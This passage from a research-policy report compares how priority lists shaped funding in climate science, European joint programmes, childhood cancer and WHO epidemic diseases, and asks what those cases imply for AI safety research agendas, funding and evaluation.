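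Few people check whether funders and researchers follow a shared agenda. Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many top-ten topics had received funding. *‘It's Powerful’ The impact of involving children and young people* reports interviews with researchers who had drawn up agendas with young people. None of the teams had searched the literature to see whether anyone had taken up their questions. According to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*, large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities.

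### Ebola came before the list

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a list of diseases that could cause epidemics and have few or no vaccines, drugs or tests. The WHO released the first version in December 2015 to guide research. By then, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had changed what funders paid for.

Fitchett, Lichtman and colleagues (2016), in *Ebola research funding*, collected funders' data on research into Ebola and the related Marburg virus from 1997 to April 2015. Of the $1.035 billion they found, funders awarded $435 million in 2014 and early 2015. Average funding rose from about $35 million a year before 2014 to over $300 million a year from 2014 on. The list cannot have caused any of this increase, because it appeared eight months after the data end.

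Research interest prompted by an outbreak tends to fade. *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* counted papers on SARS, Ebola, Zika and H1N1 flu from 2000 to 2019. For each disease, the number peaked within two years of an outbreak and then fell. SARS papers reached 716 in 2004, the year of the last known infections, and declined for the next 15 years.

If the WHO list worked, research on the listed diseases should decline less between outbreaks. The evidence on Ebola is mixed. *Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* found fewer than 50 papers a year until 2013, about 246 in 2016, nearly 800 in 2020 and around 360 in 2022. By 2022, output had fallen by more than half from its peak but was still far above its level before the epidemic. The review links the peak to an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but Covid-19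 may have raised it too. *Monitoring Symptoms of Infectious Diseases* found that about 70% of papers from 2000 to 2020 that mention MERS, another coronavirus disease, appeared in 2020.

The same source shows that being on the list does not guarantee attention. Nipah, Lassa fever, Marburg and Rift Valley fever had very few papers for WHO priority diseases. Ebola is on the same list, so the size of recent outbreaks better explains the difference. The list may still have helped the other four, since even a few papers could be an increase. A report by Policy Cures Research found that funding for emerging diseases had risen but was too reactive and too focused on vaccines, according to Research Professional News' *Emerging disease R&D rose in recent years but still left world ill-prepared*.

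The WHO has since made it easier to check whether research funding matches its priorities. In February 2026 it helped launch a public tracker that sorts funding by the 23 priorities it had set two years earlier for detecting and understanding epidemics (WHO's *Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence Research Funding Tracker launched with Pandemic PACT* (2026)). Pandemic PACT (2025), the programme that supplies the data, also tracks grants for all the high-priority diseases.

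### Which of these conditions do the AI agendas have?

The four cases differ in who wanted the research, who paid and how much the agenda left out.

| Case | Who wanted an answer, and when | Money set aside | What the agenda covered | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C report | Governments, by 2018 | No dedicated fund | One temperature limit | A cluster of new studies before the deadline |
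| European joint programming | Participating countries, with closing dates for calls | €10.2 billion for joint calls of all kinds | Ten broad themes | Thousands of projects, but a small share of budgets |
| Childhood cancer | Patients, families and professionals, with no date | Left to each funder | 23 questions, some very broad | Five questions with no funding |
| WHO disease list | Health officials, before the next epidemic | Left to each funder | A short list of diseases | Money and papers that mostly followed outbreaks |

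AI safety research has intended users and deadlines but rarely a precise question to answer. The UN Panel has a report due in 2027, but no government appears to have asked it to answer a particular question by then, as climate negotiators did with the IPCC. The forecasting studies behind the 2026 International AI Safety Report are the closest equivalent.

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for much of AI. Half a degree of warming meant the same thing in 2018 as in 2015, but a study of a chatbot's behavior that took 28 months to appear could describe a model that nobody uses any more. The Singapore Consensus dropped several topics after 14 months. A request with a deadline would suit questions that outlast individual models, such as how often criminals use AI for blackmail. AI researchers also publish faster than climate scientists, so they could meet an earlier deadline.

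The climate modellers could also combine scenarios from many teams because they had agreed on common variable names and checked every submission. The AI institutes are still working on making their results comparable. In their first joint test, they got different scores from the same model on the same maths problems. The Network's narrower focus on measurement may therefore be a necessary step towards a useful research agenda.

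Funding for AI safety research is less steady than funding for Europe's joint research programmes, where national funders have continued some joint calls without the EU's help. The Alignment Project, a £27 million fund, paid for 60 projects, but its second round did not open as planned. Even with billions of euros for joint programmes in Europe, most national research budgets stayed outside them, so a fund of this size is unlikely to realign several countries' AI research.

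The Singapore Consensus has the same problem as the childhood cancer list. A study matching AI safety grants to its topics would probably find that nearly all the grants fit. A better test would look for research that funders tend to overlook, like the children's question about hospitals. One example might be checking AI graders in Telugu or Kiswahili, since joint tests found the graders unreliable in those languages and few companies have much to gain from fixing the problem.

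AI incidents seem to attract money and attention much as outbreaks do. Germany decided to create an institute after a debate about whether attackers could use an AI model against its banks. If AI follows the pattern of SARS, interest in each danger will fade once the incident has passed. A list of research priorities written before the next incident could still influence how the new money is spent. The Ebola figures cannot show whether this works, because that epidemic came before the list.

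The largest difference is the role of companies. Crowe and colleagues could include commercial drug trials in their comparison because companies had registered them. The oil company Shell submitted scenarios to the climate database. AI companies do much of their safety research internally, on models that outsiders may be unable to study, and there seems to be no public register of these experiments. A tracker like the WHO's would show which grants matched a shared agenda but miss most of what companies spend on their own research.
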